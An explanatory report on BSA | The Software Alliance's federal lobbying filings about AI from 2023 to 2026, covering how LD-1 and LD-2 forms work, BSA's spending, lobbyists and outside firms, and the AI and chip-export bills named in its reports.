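# BSA | The Software Alliance's federal lobbying disclosures on AI, 2023–2026

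## What BSA is and what a federal lobbying report reveals

BSA is a Washington trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. Victoria Espinel has led it since 2013. It works on policy in more than 20 markets across the United States, Europe and Asia. Besides lobbying, it campaigns against the use of unlicensed software.

BSA (2026) listed 44 members in its letter to the Senate Commerce Committee on 10 July 2026. Well-known members include Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Workday. OpenAI and Cohere, which are best known for building AI models, are also listed. Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Anthropic are not. Citations of the membership need a date, because the list that BSA (2026) gave European data-protection regulators in June also included Akamai and Cloudflare. The companies that BSA (2025) welcomed in November 2025 are more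 typical of the membership: Avalara automates tax compliance, Cohesity and Veeam protect and back up data, PTC makes software for manufacturers, and Amadeus serves the travel industry.

BSA's members pay different amounts. In the German Bundestag's lobby register, BSA reported about €24.14 million in membership dues for the year to September 2025 and named Microsoft as the only member paying more than a tenth of that. Adobe reports paying BSA $875,000 a year.

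What these companies want from AI law depends largely on their place in the supply chain. A firm like Workday sells a tool to an employer, who uses it on employees or job applicants, and the tool may run on a model that a third company trained. The seller has an obvious interest in not being held responsible for what the customer or the model-maker does. In its July letter, BSA accordingly divides the industry into developers, integrators (who modify a system) and deployers (who use it), and asks Congress to give each only the duties it can carry out. A consumer platform such as Meta has more at stake in rules on user content and children, and a pure model developer has more at stake in rules on training and testing models. These categories overlap in practice. OpenAI is a BSA member, Microsoft plays all three roles, and BSA also lobbies on Section 230, the law that shields websites from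 liability for what their users post.

The association has changed its name twice. It began as the Business Software Alliance and became BSA | The Software Alliance in 2012, when BSA's then chief executive, Robert Holleyman, argued that software now reached "every aspect of modern life". On 6 January 2025 BSA (2025) announced a return to the original name, with Espinel giving more or less the opposite reason: the old name made clear that the group speaks for enterprise software. Only the brand changed. (The 2025 announcement dates the founding to 1998. Holleyman's remark in 2012 that the group had started 24 years earlier points to 1988, so 1998 looks like a slip.)

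### Who must register, and when

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) in 1995 to make paid lobbying of the federal government public. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate jointly issue the working rules in the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The guidance does not have the force of law, and the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia enforces the Act.

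A person counts as a lobbyist if a client or employer pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying activities take up at least 20% of the time they spend working for that client or employer over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official on the client's behalf. Two phone calls to two officials on the same day count as two contacts. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the research, planning and drafting that support them. Covered officials are members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice-president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior or political appointees of the agencies, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants are not covered.

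An organisation with its own lobbyists, such as BSA, must file one registration unless its lobbying expenses stay at or below $16,000 a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client, but need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 a quarter or less for lobbying. Both thresholds took effect on 1 January 2025 and are adjusted for inflation every four years. An organisation must register within 45 days after someone who meets the 20% test is taken on to make more than one contact, or makes a second contact, whichever comes first.

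The registration, form LD-1, describes expected lobbying. In its *Lobbying Registration* (2026), the outside firm Crossroads Strategies registered BSA as a client with effect from 15 March 2026, and it signed the form on 3 April. It named nine people it expected to act as lobbyists and listed past jobs in Congress for eight of them, because the LD-1 requires disclosure of any covered government post held in the previous 20 years. Under "current and anticipated" issues, it entered one sentence covering AI, privacy, intellectual property, cybersecurity and quantum technologies. The form has no line for lobbying income.

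Money appears on the LD-2, the quarterly report, which looks back. Every registrant owes one for each registration, even for a quarter with no lobbying, until it terminates the registration. The deadlines are 20 April, 20 July, 20 October and 20 January, each for the quarter just ended. A weekend moves the date to the next working day, so the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* gave 21 April as the first deadline of 2025. (A third form, the LD-203, covers political contributions twice a year.)

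### One report, line by line

Anne O. Riser signed BSA's in-house LD-2 report for the first quarter of 2026, *Lobbying Report* (2026), on 20 April, the day it was due.

The first page identifies the filer and the period, with boxes to mark an amendment, a termination or a quarter without activity. An outside firm enters its income from the client on line 12, while BSA, which reports on its own staff, enters its expenses on line 13. Each gives a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, or ticks a box if the amount is under $5,000.

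The accounting method marked on line 14 determines what the expense figure includes. Under Method A, which uses the LDA's own definitions, the filer counts staff time, overheads and everything it pays to outside firms. Staff time includes the time of employees who support the lobbying but are not lobbyists. Adding an outside firm's reported income to the client's reported expenses therefore counts the same dollars twice. A company that pays dues to a trade association must also find out what share goes on lobbying and include it in its own total, so part of a member's payment to BSA can appear in both organisations' reports. A trade association may instead choose Method C, which uses the definitions in section 162(e) of the tax code. A filer using Method C may not subtract what it spends on grassroots campaigns or on lobbying state and local officials, so its "federal" figure can include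 a good deal of spending unrelated to Congress. Filers must keep to a tax-code method for the whole calendar year, but two associations using different methods are not reporting the same quantity.

The rest of the form is the same page repeated for each issue code, the three-letter subject label on line 15. BSA used seven codes. On line 16, titled "specific lobbying issues," it described the subject and named bills. Line 17 lists the offices contacted, and line 18 lists the lobbyists active in that area.

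| Code | Subject | What BSA entered, abridged | Offices besides the House and Senate | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | Computer industry | Government IT, quantum, cybersecurity, AI, software procurement, privacy, content moderation | White House Office, Commerce, Federal Trade Commission, US Trade Representative | 4 |
| CPT | Copyright, patent, trademark | Patent and copyright protection | Copyright Office | 3 |
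| EDU | Education | Workforce development and retraining | White House Office | 3 |
| INT | Intelligence | Surveillance of electronic communications | None | 3 |
| TRD | Trade | Market access for software, trade agreements | Commerce, State, US Trade Representative, White House Office | 3 |
| DEF | Defence | The yearly defence bill (NDAA) | None | 4 |
| LAW | Law enforcement | Police access to digital evidence | None | 3 |

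The Clerk of the House's list of lobbying issue codes includes railroads and beverages but not AI, so filers usually report AI work under computer industry or science and technology. BSA listed AI as one of seven topics on its computer industry (CPI) page, with nine bill numbers under that entry. On its trade page, BSA also listed a bill relevant to AI, the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns export controls on technology that foreign users reach over a network. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss that bill.

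The page-per-code design also limits what a reader can work out. BSA listed the Federal Trade Commission on its CPI page, but line 17 covers the whole page, so the contact could have been about AI, privacy, or any of the other five topics there. A reader also can't tell which of those topics each of the four lobbyists worked on.

Line 16 is the most informative part of the form and the least uniform. The Clerk of the House's *Page Two* tells filers to list the issues "actually lobbied". The joint guidance adds that a bill number alone is not enough. A member of the public should be able to tell from the report alone what the client cared about, which for a long bill means naming the provisions. The guidance's model entry cites a spending bill, the title within it, and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration". BSA's defence page is much less specific. It lists "National Defense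 Authorization Act generally" and the House and Senate versions for fiscal year 2026, but not which provisions BSA supported or opposed. The 2026 act had also become law in December 2025, before the quarter began. BSA may have been lobbying on how agencies carry it out, or the text may have been left over from an earlier report, but the page doesn't show which.

The remaining lines cover changes to the registration, foreign entities with an interest in the issues, and any convictions of the listed lobbyists for bribery, fraud and similar offences.

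### What the form has no place for

An LD-2 has no field for the filer's position, so a company fighting a bill and a company that helped draft it can file identical entries. In its July letter, BSA plainly stated what it wants, including a national AI standard that overrides state rules, but a filer can lobby for years without stating such goals on an LD-2.

The form also has no place to record who was contacted, when, how many times, or what anyone said. An entry of "U.S. SENATE" may stand for one call to a junior aide or fifty meetings with committee chairs. The expense figure is a single sum for the quarter. BSA does not divide it among the seven codes or the topics within them, so these filings contain no figure for its spending on AI lobbying. Dividing the total by the number of codes or bills would not produce a meaningful estimate.

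BSA can lawfully leave some contacts and some people out of its reports. A conversation with a career official at the Commerce Department is generally not a lobbying contact. BSA does not have to name employees below the 20% threshold, although their time counts towards the expenses. Shaundra Watson, the senior policy director who signed the July letter, is not among the lobbyists in the April report. The two documents cover different quarters and her absence does not suggest a breach, but it shows that the list of lobbyists omits some people who argue BSA's case on AI.

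### How far to trust the filings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tests a sample of these reports every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (30 June 2026), GAO drew 101 LD-2s at random from the 71,497 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, leaving out reports with no activity or with less than $5,000. It interviewed each filer and asked for written proof of the report's contents.

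Income and expense figures were the best documented. Filers could support them for an estimated 94% of reports, and only about 2% of those were off by $10,000 or more. Filers had documents for all the relevant issue codes in 87% of reports and for all the individual lobbyists in 80%. Where they had reported contacts, they could document them in 84% of cases for the Senate, 82% for the House and 81% for federal agencies. The margins of error are up to 10 percentage points, and up to 14 for the agencies. Missing paperwork does not prove that an entry is false, since the LDA does not require anyone to keep records.

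Filers may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' past government jobs in about 22% of reports, the weakest result for any item. They amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

These numbers are reassuring for adding up spending, but less so for tracking AI bills. GAO published no accuracy rate for line 16, the free-text field where filers name bills. It checked whether a filer could justify the code CPI, which is a much easier test than whether the filer lobbied on each bill named beneath it. GAO does not look for organisations that failed to register, or for lobbying that a registered filer left out. BSA was not in the sample, so the rates describe filers in general.

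The LDA allows penalties of up to $200,000 for each civil violation and up to five years in prison for a criminal one. In practice, enforcement mostly means getting lobbyists to file missing reports. The US Attorney's Office had received 12,391 referrals for unfiled reports covering 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 about 46% of those had ended with the lobbyist filing. Officials told GAO of no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist under the LDA in 2025.

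## How much BSA spends and who lobbies for it

BSA reported lobbying costs of $2,544,374 for October 2023 to September 2024, about 8% of its $30.3 million in total expenses. The figure comes from Business Software Alliance's *Form 990*, the annual return that US non-profits file with the IRS. This report does not have BSA's quarterly in-house lobbying totals for any quarter since the start of 2023, so the tax return is the best guide to how much it spends.

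The two forms measure slightly different things. The return uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which extends beyond the federal government, so BSA probably spent less than $2.54 million lobbying Congress and federal officials. The return also has a separate $1,726,778 entry for "policy", which is not a lobbying total.

BSA's return reports its full $2,544,374 in lobbying spending as fees paid to non-employees, but the figure probably includes staff costs, which the return doesn't list separately. None of BSA's five best-paid contractors is a Washington lobbying firm. The fifth, a Barcelona law firm that supports BSA's work against unlicensed software, received $351,598. Any Washington lobbying firm therefore received no more than that, and BSA would have needed at least eight of them to spend the whole sum on outside lobbying.

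BSA's income that year included $16.2 million in dues and $10.2 million in settlements. The dues are well below the €24.14 million that BSA reported to the German lobby register for the following year. Dues may have risen, or the German figure may include other income.

Members can't deduct the lobbying share of their dues from taxable income, so BSA has to estimate that share for them. In 2023–24 its estimate was too low:

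| Step in BSA's calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lobbying and political spending in the year | $2,544,374 |
| Adjustment carried over from the year before | −$583,500 |
| Total to set against dues | $1,960,874 |
| Amount BSA told members was not deductible | $1,190,919 |
| Shortfall carried into the next year's estimate | $769,955 |

The amount in the notices works out at 7.5% of the $15.9 million in dues used for this calculation. Actual spending was about 16%.

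### The in-house team

BSA's in-house reports list four lobbyists: Craig Albright, Bruce Miller, Danielle Brown and Jessica Salmoiraghi. They are a small part of BSA's staff, which numbered 56 in 2023.

Albright is the most senior of the four. Merica (2024), in *BSA SVP US GR Emphasizes Importance of Tech Education on Policy Development*, described Albright as BSA's top lobbyist and a senior vice-president. The tax return lists Albright as vice-president for legislative strategy, with pay of $455,820, the fourth highest at BSA. Albright told Merica that on AI "we are pushing on an open door" in Congress, because lawmakers want to learn about it, and called educating them "the primary thing that we do". Miller and Brown are senior directors of legislative strategy, according to Business Software Alliance's *BSA Legislative Strategy Senior Directors Danielle Brown and Bruce Miller* (2024),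 a notice that The Hill, a Washington newspaper, had put both on its list of top lobbyists.

The division of work among BSA's lobbyists has barely changed. The *Lobbying Report* that BSA signed on 22 April 2024 lists Albright, Miller and Brown under all seven issue codes, and Salmoiraghi only under computer industry (CPI) and defence (DEF). The *Lobbying Report* of 21 January 2025 has the same assignments, and the number of lobbyists under each code was unchanged in the first quarter of 2026. Salmoiraghi's two codes suggest a focus on government technology and purchasing, though the filings give no job titles.

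BSA reports its AI work under CPI, the issue code that lists all four lobbyists, so the filings don't identify an AI specialist. BSA left the column for past government posts blank for all four in both 2024 reports, but it may have disclosed such posts in an earlier filing.

### The offices BSA contacts

In both 2024 reports, BSA listed the House and the Senate under every code. The other offices it named were the White House Office, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the US Trade Representative and the Copyright Office.

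By the first quarter of 2026, BSA had added one agency to the list, the State Department, under trade. BSA lobbied on the defence bill, cybersecurity and federal software purchasing, but none of these three reports lists the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying. BSA may have raised those subjects with Congress instead. Its staff may also have spoken to career officials, which it would not usually have to report.

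### The outside firms

Ridge Path Strategies, a small firm run by Brian Diffell, took BSA on as a client on 18 April 2025. Ridge Path Strategies (2025) reported $15,000 from BSA for the second quarter, with Diffell as the only lobbyist. One entry covered digital services trade. The other, filed under the defence code, covered cybersecurity and government procurement. The firm listed no office contacted on trade, and its report did not mention AI.

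Ridge Path Strategies (2026) reported $30,000 for the last quarter of the year. The firm added AI to the trade entry and now listed the Commerce Department and the House as contacts there. It also named a second lobbyist, Madison Smith, a former majority staff director of the Senate Finance Committee's trade subcommittee. Diffell had worked for the Republican leadership in both chambers, so BSA was paying for Republican contacts and trade expertise while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House.

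Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) described a White House meeting that quarter, on 10 December, at which industry figures pressed President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for more exports of AI chips and tools. Ridge Path's contact with Commerce may also have concerned exports, but its entry is too brief to tell.

BSA's arrangement with Ridge Path may already be over. *Business Software Alliance, Inc*, a page on Congress.wiki, which repackages lobbying data, includes a Ridge Path filing marked "4T", apparently the code for a fourth-quarter termination.

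Crossroads Strategies came next, in March 2026. Its team is much larger and includes eight lobbyists with past government posts, five of whom worked for Democrats and three for Republicans. Lucia Panza was counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer and to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Ivelisse Porroa-Garcia was policy director of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, and Will Courtney was chief of staff to Representative David Kustoff, a Tennessee Republican. The firm put AI first in its list of subjects and filed the whole list under CPI. A firm hired mainly for other work would be less likely to list AI first, though the order may mean nothing.

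BSA probably hired another lobbying firm in 2025, but neither the firm's name nor its client is confirmed. Mike Nielsen signed two reports for a firm at 1307 New York Avenue in Washington. The *Lobbying Report* of 19 April 2025 lists five issue codes, and the *Lobbying Report* of 21 July lists the same seven that BSA uses. Both name five lobbyists: Sam Geduldig, Jay Cranford, John Stipicevic, Scott Riplinger and Martha Miller. Much of the text matches BSA's in-house reports almost word for word, including a long sentence about market access for software. Firms often copy a client's wording, so BSA is the likely client, although another client with the same agenda could have supplied similar text. Looking up the Senate ID on both reports, 76992-1002781, would identify the client.

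| Who lobbied | Period | Lobbyists named | Code with AI | Income from BSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA's own staff | First and last quarters of 2024, first of 2026 | 4 | CPI | Not applicable |
| Ridge Path Strategies | Second quarter of 2025 | 1 | None | $15,000 |
| Ridge Path Strategies | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2 | Trade | $30,000 |
| Crossroads Strategies | From 15 March 2026 | 9 expected | CPI | No line on the registration |
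| Firm at 1307 New York Avenue (client unconfirmed) | First two quarters of 2025 | 5 | CPI | Missing |

### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding the firms' income to BSA's in-house expenses would count some of the money twice. If BSA had reported $500,000 for the fourth quarter of 2025 (an invented number), that total would already include the $30,000 it paid Ridge Path, leaving $470,000 in other spending. Adding the two reports would wrongly give a total of $530,000.

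Dues can cause further double counting. About $66,000 of Adobe's $875,000 yearly payment would count as lobbying at the 7.5% rate in BSA's 2023–24 notices, or about $140,000 at the 16% that BSA actually spent. Adobe would include its share in its own LD-2, BSA would report the money when it spent it, and a firm such as Ridge Path would report it as income. The same dollar could then appear in three filings and be counted three times in a total for the whole software industry.

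Ridge Path registered its client as "Business Software Alliance, Inc.", while Crossroads entered "BSA Business Software Alliance, Inc." The lobbying database keeps separate client records for the two names, so a careless search can also miss some of the spending. The Congress.wiki page, for example, lists only Ridge Path's filings, so a reader could take BSA for a minor client with two lobbyists when it has an in-house team of four.

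### Why $30,000 does not yield an AI figure

Congress.wiki divides each filing's amount evenly among its issue codes. Ridge Path's $30,000 filing listed two codes, so this method assigns $15,000 to trade and $15,000 to defence. The trade entry covers both "digital services trade and artificial intelligence". Splitting its share again would give AI $7,500, which assumes that the firm spent equal effort on each code and on each topic within the trade code. The filing doesn't show how the lobbyists divided their time, which could have gone almost entirely to digital trade or to AI.

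Comparing the two quarters doesn't help much to isolate spending on AI either. Ridge Path's income doubled to $30,000 when the firm added AI to its trade entry, but it also added a second lobbyist, and the earlier period was shorter because the contract began on 18 April. A higher fee for the same work could also explain the increase.

### BSA beside other lobbying groups

BSA is a small spender by Washington standards. Legis1, a data site that compiles LD-2 filings, ranked the US Chamber of Commerce first in 2025 with $71.2 million, about 28 times the $2.54 million on BSA's tax return. The ratio is only a rough indication because the Chamber represents business in general and the two amounts cover different years. Bloomberg Government put all federal lobbying in 2025 at about $5.3 billion, of which BSA's amount would be roughly one dollar in every 2,000.

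*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 81 lobbyists working on AI for the Chamber in 2023 and 42 for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. BSA's CPI page listed four in-house lobbyists in early 2024. Any outside lobbyists would add to that number, but BSA would need 38 of them to match the Business Roundtable.

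BSA's number of lobbyists looks more typical when compared with software companies. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, and that 200 software and services companies accounted for 30% of them. That is about 1,050 lobbyists, or an average of at least five per company, since one lobbyist can work for several. BSA would be near that average with six lobbyists, four of its own employees and two from Ridge Path, and would have eleven if the unconfirmed firm were included.

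The number of AI lobbyists rose by nearly 170% in three years, which implies a starting point of about 1,300. This somewhat overstates the growth in lobbying on AI policy itself, because the full study, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), also counted lobbyists who reported working on data centres or autonomous vehicles, and a single mention was enough to qualify.

BSA's in-house numbers do not follow that curve. The association had four lobbyists under the code that includes AI at the start of both 2024 and 2026. The confirmed expansion came from outside firms, first with Ridge Path's new trade entry in late 2025 and then with the nine people at Crossroads. Before it added AI, Ridge Path filed for BSA under the trade and defence codes, which were also part of a wider rise in lobbying. Bloomberg Government found that trade filings rose by 42% from 2024 to 2025 and defence filings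 by 14%.

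## Which AI measures the filings name

BSA named 13 AI measures in five in-house reports signed between April 2024 and April 2026. Twelve of them appear on the computer industry (CPI) page, in an entry that always begins with "the development of Artificial Intelligence generally". The other, the Remote Access Security Act, is on the trade page.

The five reports cover the first half of 2024, the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. BSA also had to file reports for the quarters in between, so it may have started listing a measure earlier than the table shows. It could have started listing the first four in 2023.

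| Earliest of the five reports | Measure | Bill numbers BSA gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | National AI Commission Act | H.R. 4223 | Expired |
| January–March 2024 | Federal AI Risk Management Act | S. 3205, H.R. 6936 | Expired |
| January–March 2024 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | S. 3312 | Expired |
| January–March 2024 | CREATE AI Act | S. 2714, then H.R. 2385 | Expired, then reintroduced |
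| April–June 2024 | PREPARED for AI Act | S. 4495 | Expired after a committee approved it |
| January–March 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | S. 146, H.R. 633 | Law since 19 May 2025 |
| January–March 2025 | Remote Access Security Act (trade page) | H.R. 2683 | Passed the House |
| April–June 2025 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | S. 1792 | Introduced |
| April–June 2025 | RISE Act | S. 2081 | Introduced |
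| April–June 2025 | No Adversarial AI Act | H.R. 4142 | Introduced |
| January–March 2026 | SANDBOX Act | S. 2750 | Introduced |
| January–March 2026 | GAIN AI Act | S. 3150 | Introduced |
| January–March 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act | H.R. 6875 | Approved by a House committee |

Only one of the 13, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is known to have become law. It was the only entry under enacted legislation on 3 August 2026 in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills.

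### 2024: risk management and research

The *Lobbying Report* that BSA signed on 22 April 2024 mostly lists bills about the government's own handling of AI. The House and Senate versions of the Federal AI Risk Management Act would have made federal agencies follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) risk-management framework, which companies may use voluntarily. H.R. 4223 would have set up a national commission to recommend AI policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*. The CREATE AI Act would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers computing power, according to a news item that BSA republished.

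S. 3312 would have regulated private companies the most, with provisions for risk assessments, transparency reports, and standards for testing AI systems. It would also have directed NIST to recommend how agencies should oversee high-impact AI in each sector and to research ways to tell AI-generated content from human work.

BSA added one AI bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, in its *Lobbying Report* of 22 July 2024. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis had introduced it in June, the last month of the quarter the report covered. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, described it as a risk-based framework for how federal agencies buy and use AI, with a council of chief AI officers. The bill was thus partly about purchasing rules that matter to companies selling software to the government. The Senate Homeland Security Committee approved it in July.

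Neither 2024 report names the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to assess the effects of automated decisions about things like jobs and credit. The most similar bill BSA named is S. 3312.

All of these bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### 2025: a new list

BSA listed only two measures under AI in its *Lobbying Report* of 21 April 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the CREATE AI Act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of notice. The CREATE AI Act was the only AI bill carried over from the 2024 list.

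Bill numbers restart with each Congress, so the CREATE AI Act returned as H.R. 2385. Its old number, S. 2714, now refers to a bill on age checks for chatbots, which Steptoe lists as the CHAT Act. Anyone searching BSA's filings by bill number therefore also needs to check the year. BSA doesn't always list both chambers' versions of a bill. It gave two numbers for TAKE IT DOWN but only the Senate number for the GAIN AI Act, whose House version is H.R. 5885.

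The *Lobbying Report* of 21 July 2025 added three bills, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the RISE Act. The first would protect workers from retaliation for reporting security flaws or legal violations at AI companies. The second would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their product, provided they publish certain technical information about it. BSA's entries for the two bills look the same, even though the bills would have opposite effects on developers' liability.

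The third addition, the No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142), would keep AI from China and other adversary countries out of federal agencies. BSA left out the "No", which reverses the meaning of the name.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025, too late for the July report. According to the law firm Wiley's *Congressional Activity on AI Builds on White House’s Action Plan*, the bill would have the White House science office run a programme that temporarily exempts companies from some federal requirements, such as licensing, while they test AI products. BSA included the bill in the *Lobbying Report* of 20 April 2026, along with two bills on chip exports.

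### Chips and rented computing power

BSA named no export-control bill under AI or trade in either 2024 report. By April 2026 it listed three, which regulate two different things.

US export controls traditionally apply to items. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and a company must get a licence before shipping a listed AI chip to China.

Companies can get around the export rules on advanced chips by renting access to them. For example, a Shanghai company that cannot buy 1,000 advanced chips could open an account with a data centre in Virginia and train its model on the same chips there. It would get most of what it wanted from the chips, but no hardware would cross a border, and Commerce has generally treated computing time as a service outside the export rules.

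The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act concern exports of advanced AI chips. The GAIN AI Act would require companies to certify that US buyers had priority before they could get a licence to export these chips to a country of concern. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review such exports and block them, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026.

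Both bills followed the Trump administration's decision in July 2025 to let US companies resume selling certain advanced chips to China. The law firm Mintz (2025) described a letter objecting that these chips had proved critical to Chinese AI development.

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network, such as by renting chips from a cloud company. This control is harder to run because there is no shipment to inspect. A cloud company would have to know who each customer is, who owns it, and perhaps what it is running, for as long as the account stays open. Setting up a shell company to rent computing power may also be cheaper than smuggling chips. But a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, which isn't possible once a chip has reached China.

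The chip bills would directly regulate companies that export chips, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would regulate companies that rent out computing power, including BSA members Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. These members also buy AI chips, so they could benefit from the priority the GAIN AI Act would give US buyers.

BSA listed the Remote Access Security Act at the end of an entry about international trade agreements, after electronic commerce and government procurement. The House passed the bill in January 2026, during the quarter that BSA's April report covers.

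BSA's April 2026 list leaves out the RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879), which would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern, with an exception for approved US buyers abroad. BSA may have been less interested in this bill than in the AI OVERWATCH Act, or may have focused on the latter because it was advancing.

### How BSA keeps the list

BSA adds new bills to the end of its AI entry, and in these reports it removed old ones only between one Congress and the next. The entry listed five bills in April 2024 and six in July. The count fell to three in April 2025, after the new Congress began, then rose to six and later nine. The next Congress begins in January 2027.

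The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows the effect. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and BSA still listed it under both bill numbers in April 2026. There could be a good reason, since platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal process and the Federal Trade Commission, which BSA listed as a contact, enforces that part of the law. But other entries look like leftovers:

- BSA misspelt the coming defence bill as "Fiscal Yeary 2025" in April 2024. The same misspelling was there in July, and BSA still called the bill "upcoming" although it now had a number.
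- Both 2024 reports list the US-EU Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the EU's top court had struck down in 2020.
- BSA listed the Safeguarding American Innovation Act without a number in April 2025. In July it added the bill again with a number and left the first mention in place, and both were still there in April 2026.

A bill's first appearance on the list is therefore better evidence of lobbying than its later appearances, because someone at BSA had to decide to add it, and no decision was needed to keep it there.

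The first report to name a bill can cover a quarter that ended before the bill was introduced. BSA listed H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act, in its report for January to March 2025. Representative Mike Lawler appears to have introduced the bill on 7 April, a week after the quarter ended and two weeks before BSA signed the report, so BSA could not have lobbied on a bill with that number during the quarter.

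BSA could still have lobbied on the proposal before the bill was introduced. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, and sponsors often share drafts before introducing a bill. BSA may have discussed the draft in March and added the bill number in April. The same report lists the House and Senate defence bills for fiscal year 2026, which members did not introduce until that summer. BSA's bill lists seem to reflect what its staff were following when they prepared each report, as well as what they had lobbied on in the quarter.

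### The same words from an outside firm

The unconfirmed firm at 1307 New York Avenue filed its own *Lobbying Report* on 21 July 2025. Its AI entry matches BSA's word for word, including the missing "No" in H.R. 4142. BSA signed its report at 2:38 that afternoon, and the firm signed at 6:21.

The two reports differ mainly in punctuation, the order of the issue codes and the offices contacted, since the firm listed only the House and Senate. BSA probably sent the firm its own text. Either way, both reports contain the same list, so a bill's appearance in both should not count as separate evidence that it mattered.

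The firm's next *Lobbying Report*, of 20 October 2025, added the SANDBOX Act. BSA's April 2026 entry lists the same AI bills in the same order, followed by the two chip bills. If the firm was still copying BSA, the SANDBOX Act was probably on BSA's list by October 2025.

BSA's two confirmed outside firms wrote much shorter entries. Crossroads Strategies named no bill when it registered. Ridge Path Strategies' *4th Quarter* (2026) report lists one under defence, S. 1071, which was the final 2026 defence act. BSA's April 2026 report lists only earlier versions of the act, so a search for S. 1071 would find Ridge Path's report but not BSA's.

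### What "generally" can cover

BSA can use the word "generally" to report work on AI that is not tied to a bill. Axios (2024) reported in February that BSA staff had recently met members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee about AI and privacy. BSA wanted a law requiring impact assessments (documented reviews of a system's risks) for high-risk uses of AI. BSA's April 2024 lobbying report mentions neither the committees nor impact assessments. If BSA counted any of those meetings as lobbying contacts in that quarter, the entries for AI "generally", the House and the Senate would have covered them.

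The same phrase could cover the Trump administration's AI Action Plan or federal preemption of state AI laws. Neither appears by name in any of the five in-house reports or in the outside firm's October report. Timing partly explains the plan's absence, since the administration published it on 23 July 2025, two days after BSA signed its second-quarter report. The absence of preemption is more surprising, because in May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws. BSA's report for that quarter doesn't list the bill either. BSA may not have lobbied on the pause, or it may have reported that work as AI "generally".

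BSA made its clearest request for preemption later, in the *BSA Letter to US Senate Commerce Committee on AI Legislative Priorities* (2026). Any lobbying in July 2026 belongs in the third-quarter report.

The entry "National Defense Authorization Act generally" is even broader. The yearly defence bill runs to thousands of pages, and members of Congress use it to pass measures that might not pass alone. On its TechPost site, the Business Software Alliance wrote that the final 2026 act contained "several concrete policy measures" to strengthen security and help the government adopt technology. The entry could cover lobbying on any of them.

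Two AI measures were also nearly included in that act. The Senate's version, S. 2296, contained a form of the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators removed it from the final text. House leaders considered adding preemption. BSA could have lobbied on either measure in late 2025 and reported it as work on the defence bill.

One defence bill appears in the filings under two names. BSA lists H.R. 3838 on its CPI page as the SPEED Act, a bill about defence purchasing. The House later used that bill for its whole 2026 defence act, which BSA lists on its defence page as the "House FY26 NDAA".

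## How the filings compare with BSA's public positions

BSA publishes far more about AI policy than it discloses in its lobbying reports, partly because the LDA does not count published articles, testimony to congressional committees, or comments answering an agency's published request as lobbying contacts. Letters to senators about legislation have no such exemption. When BSA's lobbyists work on an issue, BSA must list the bills and executive branch actions involved, as far as practicable. Its reports can therefore legitimately omit a subject that BSA only wrote about in public, but they should include any subject its lobbyists raised with Congress, at least in general terms.

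### Risk rules

BSA has distinguished between the duties of developers and deployers since at least March 2023, when it published a paper on the subject. In August that year it published *Impact Assessments: A Key Part of AI Accountability*. By February 2024 it wanted a law requiring impact assessments for high-risk uses, according to Axios.

For example, a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants knows what data it used and how it tested for bias. The employer knows which jobs it uses the tool for, whether anyone reviews the rankings, and what happens to applicants near the bottom. If each company assesses its own part, neither has to answer for facts it can't know.

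In its July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA kept the split, with integrators as a third group, and the idea of high-risk uses. It gave critical infrastructure and eligibility for "important life opportunities" as examples of high-risk uses, and budget forecasting as a use that raises less concern. But it no longer mentioned impact assessments. It also argued that regulators should request documents when they see a potential violation rather than require routine reporting, which it said is burdensome and risks exposing trade secrets.

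A company could still write an assessment and keep it on file under that arrangement, so BSA may not have changed its mind. But it had stopped asking for the requirement, at least in a letter setting out seven priorities, possibly in part because of the change of government.

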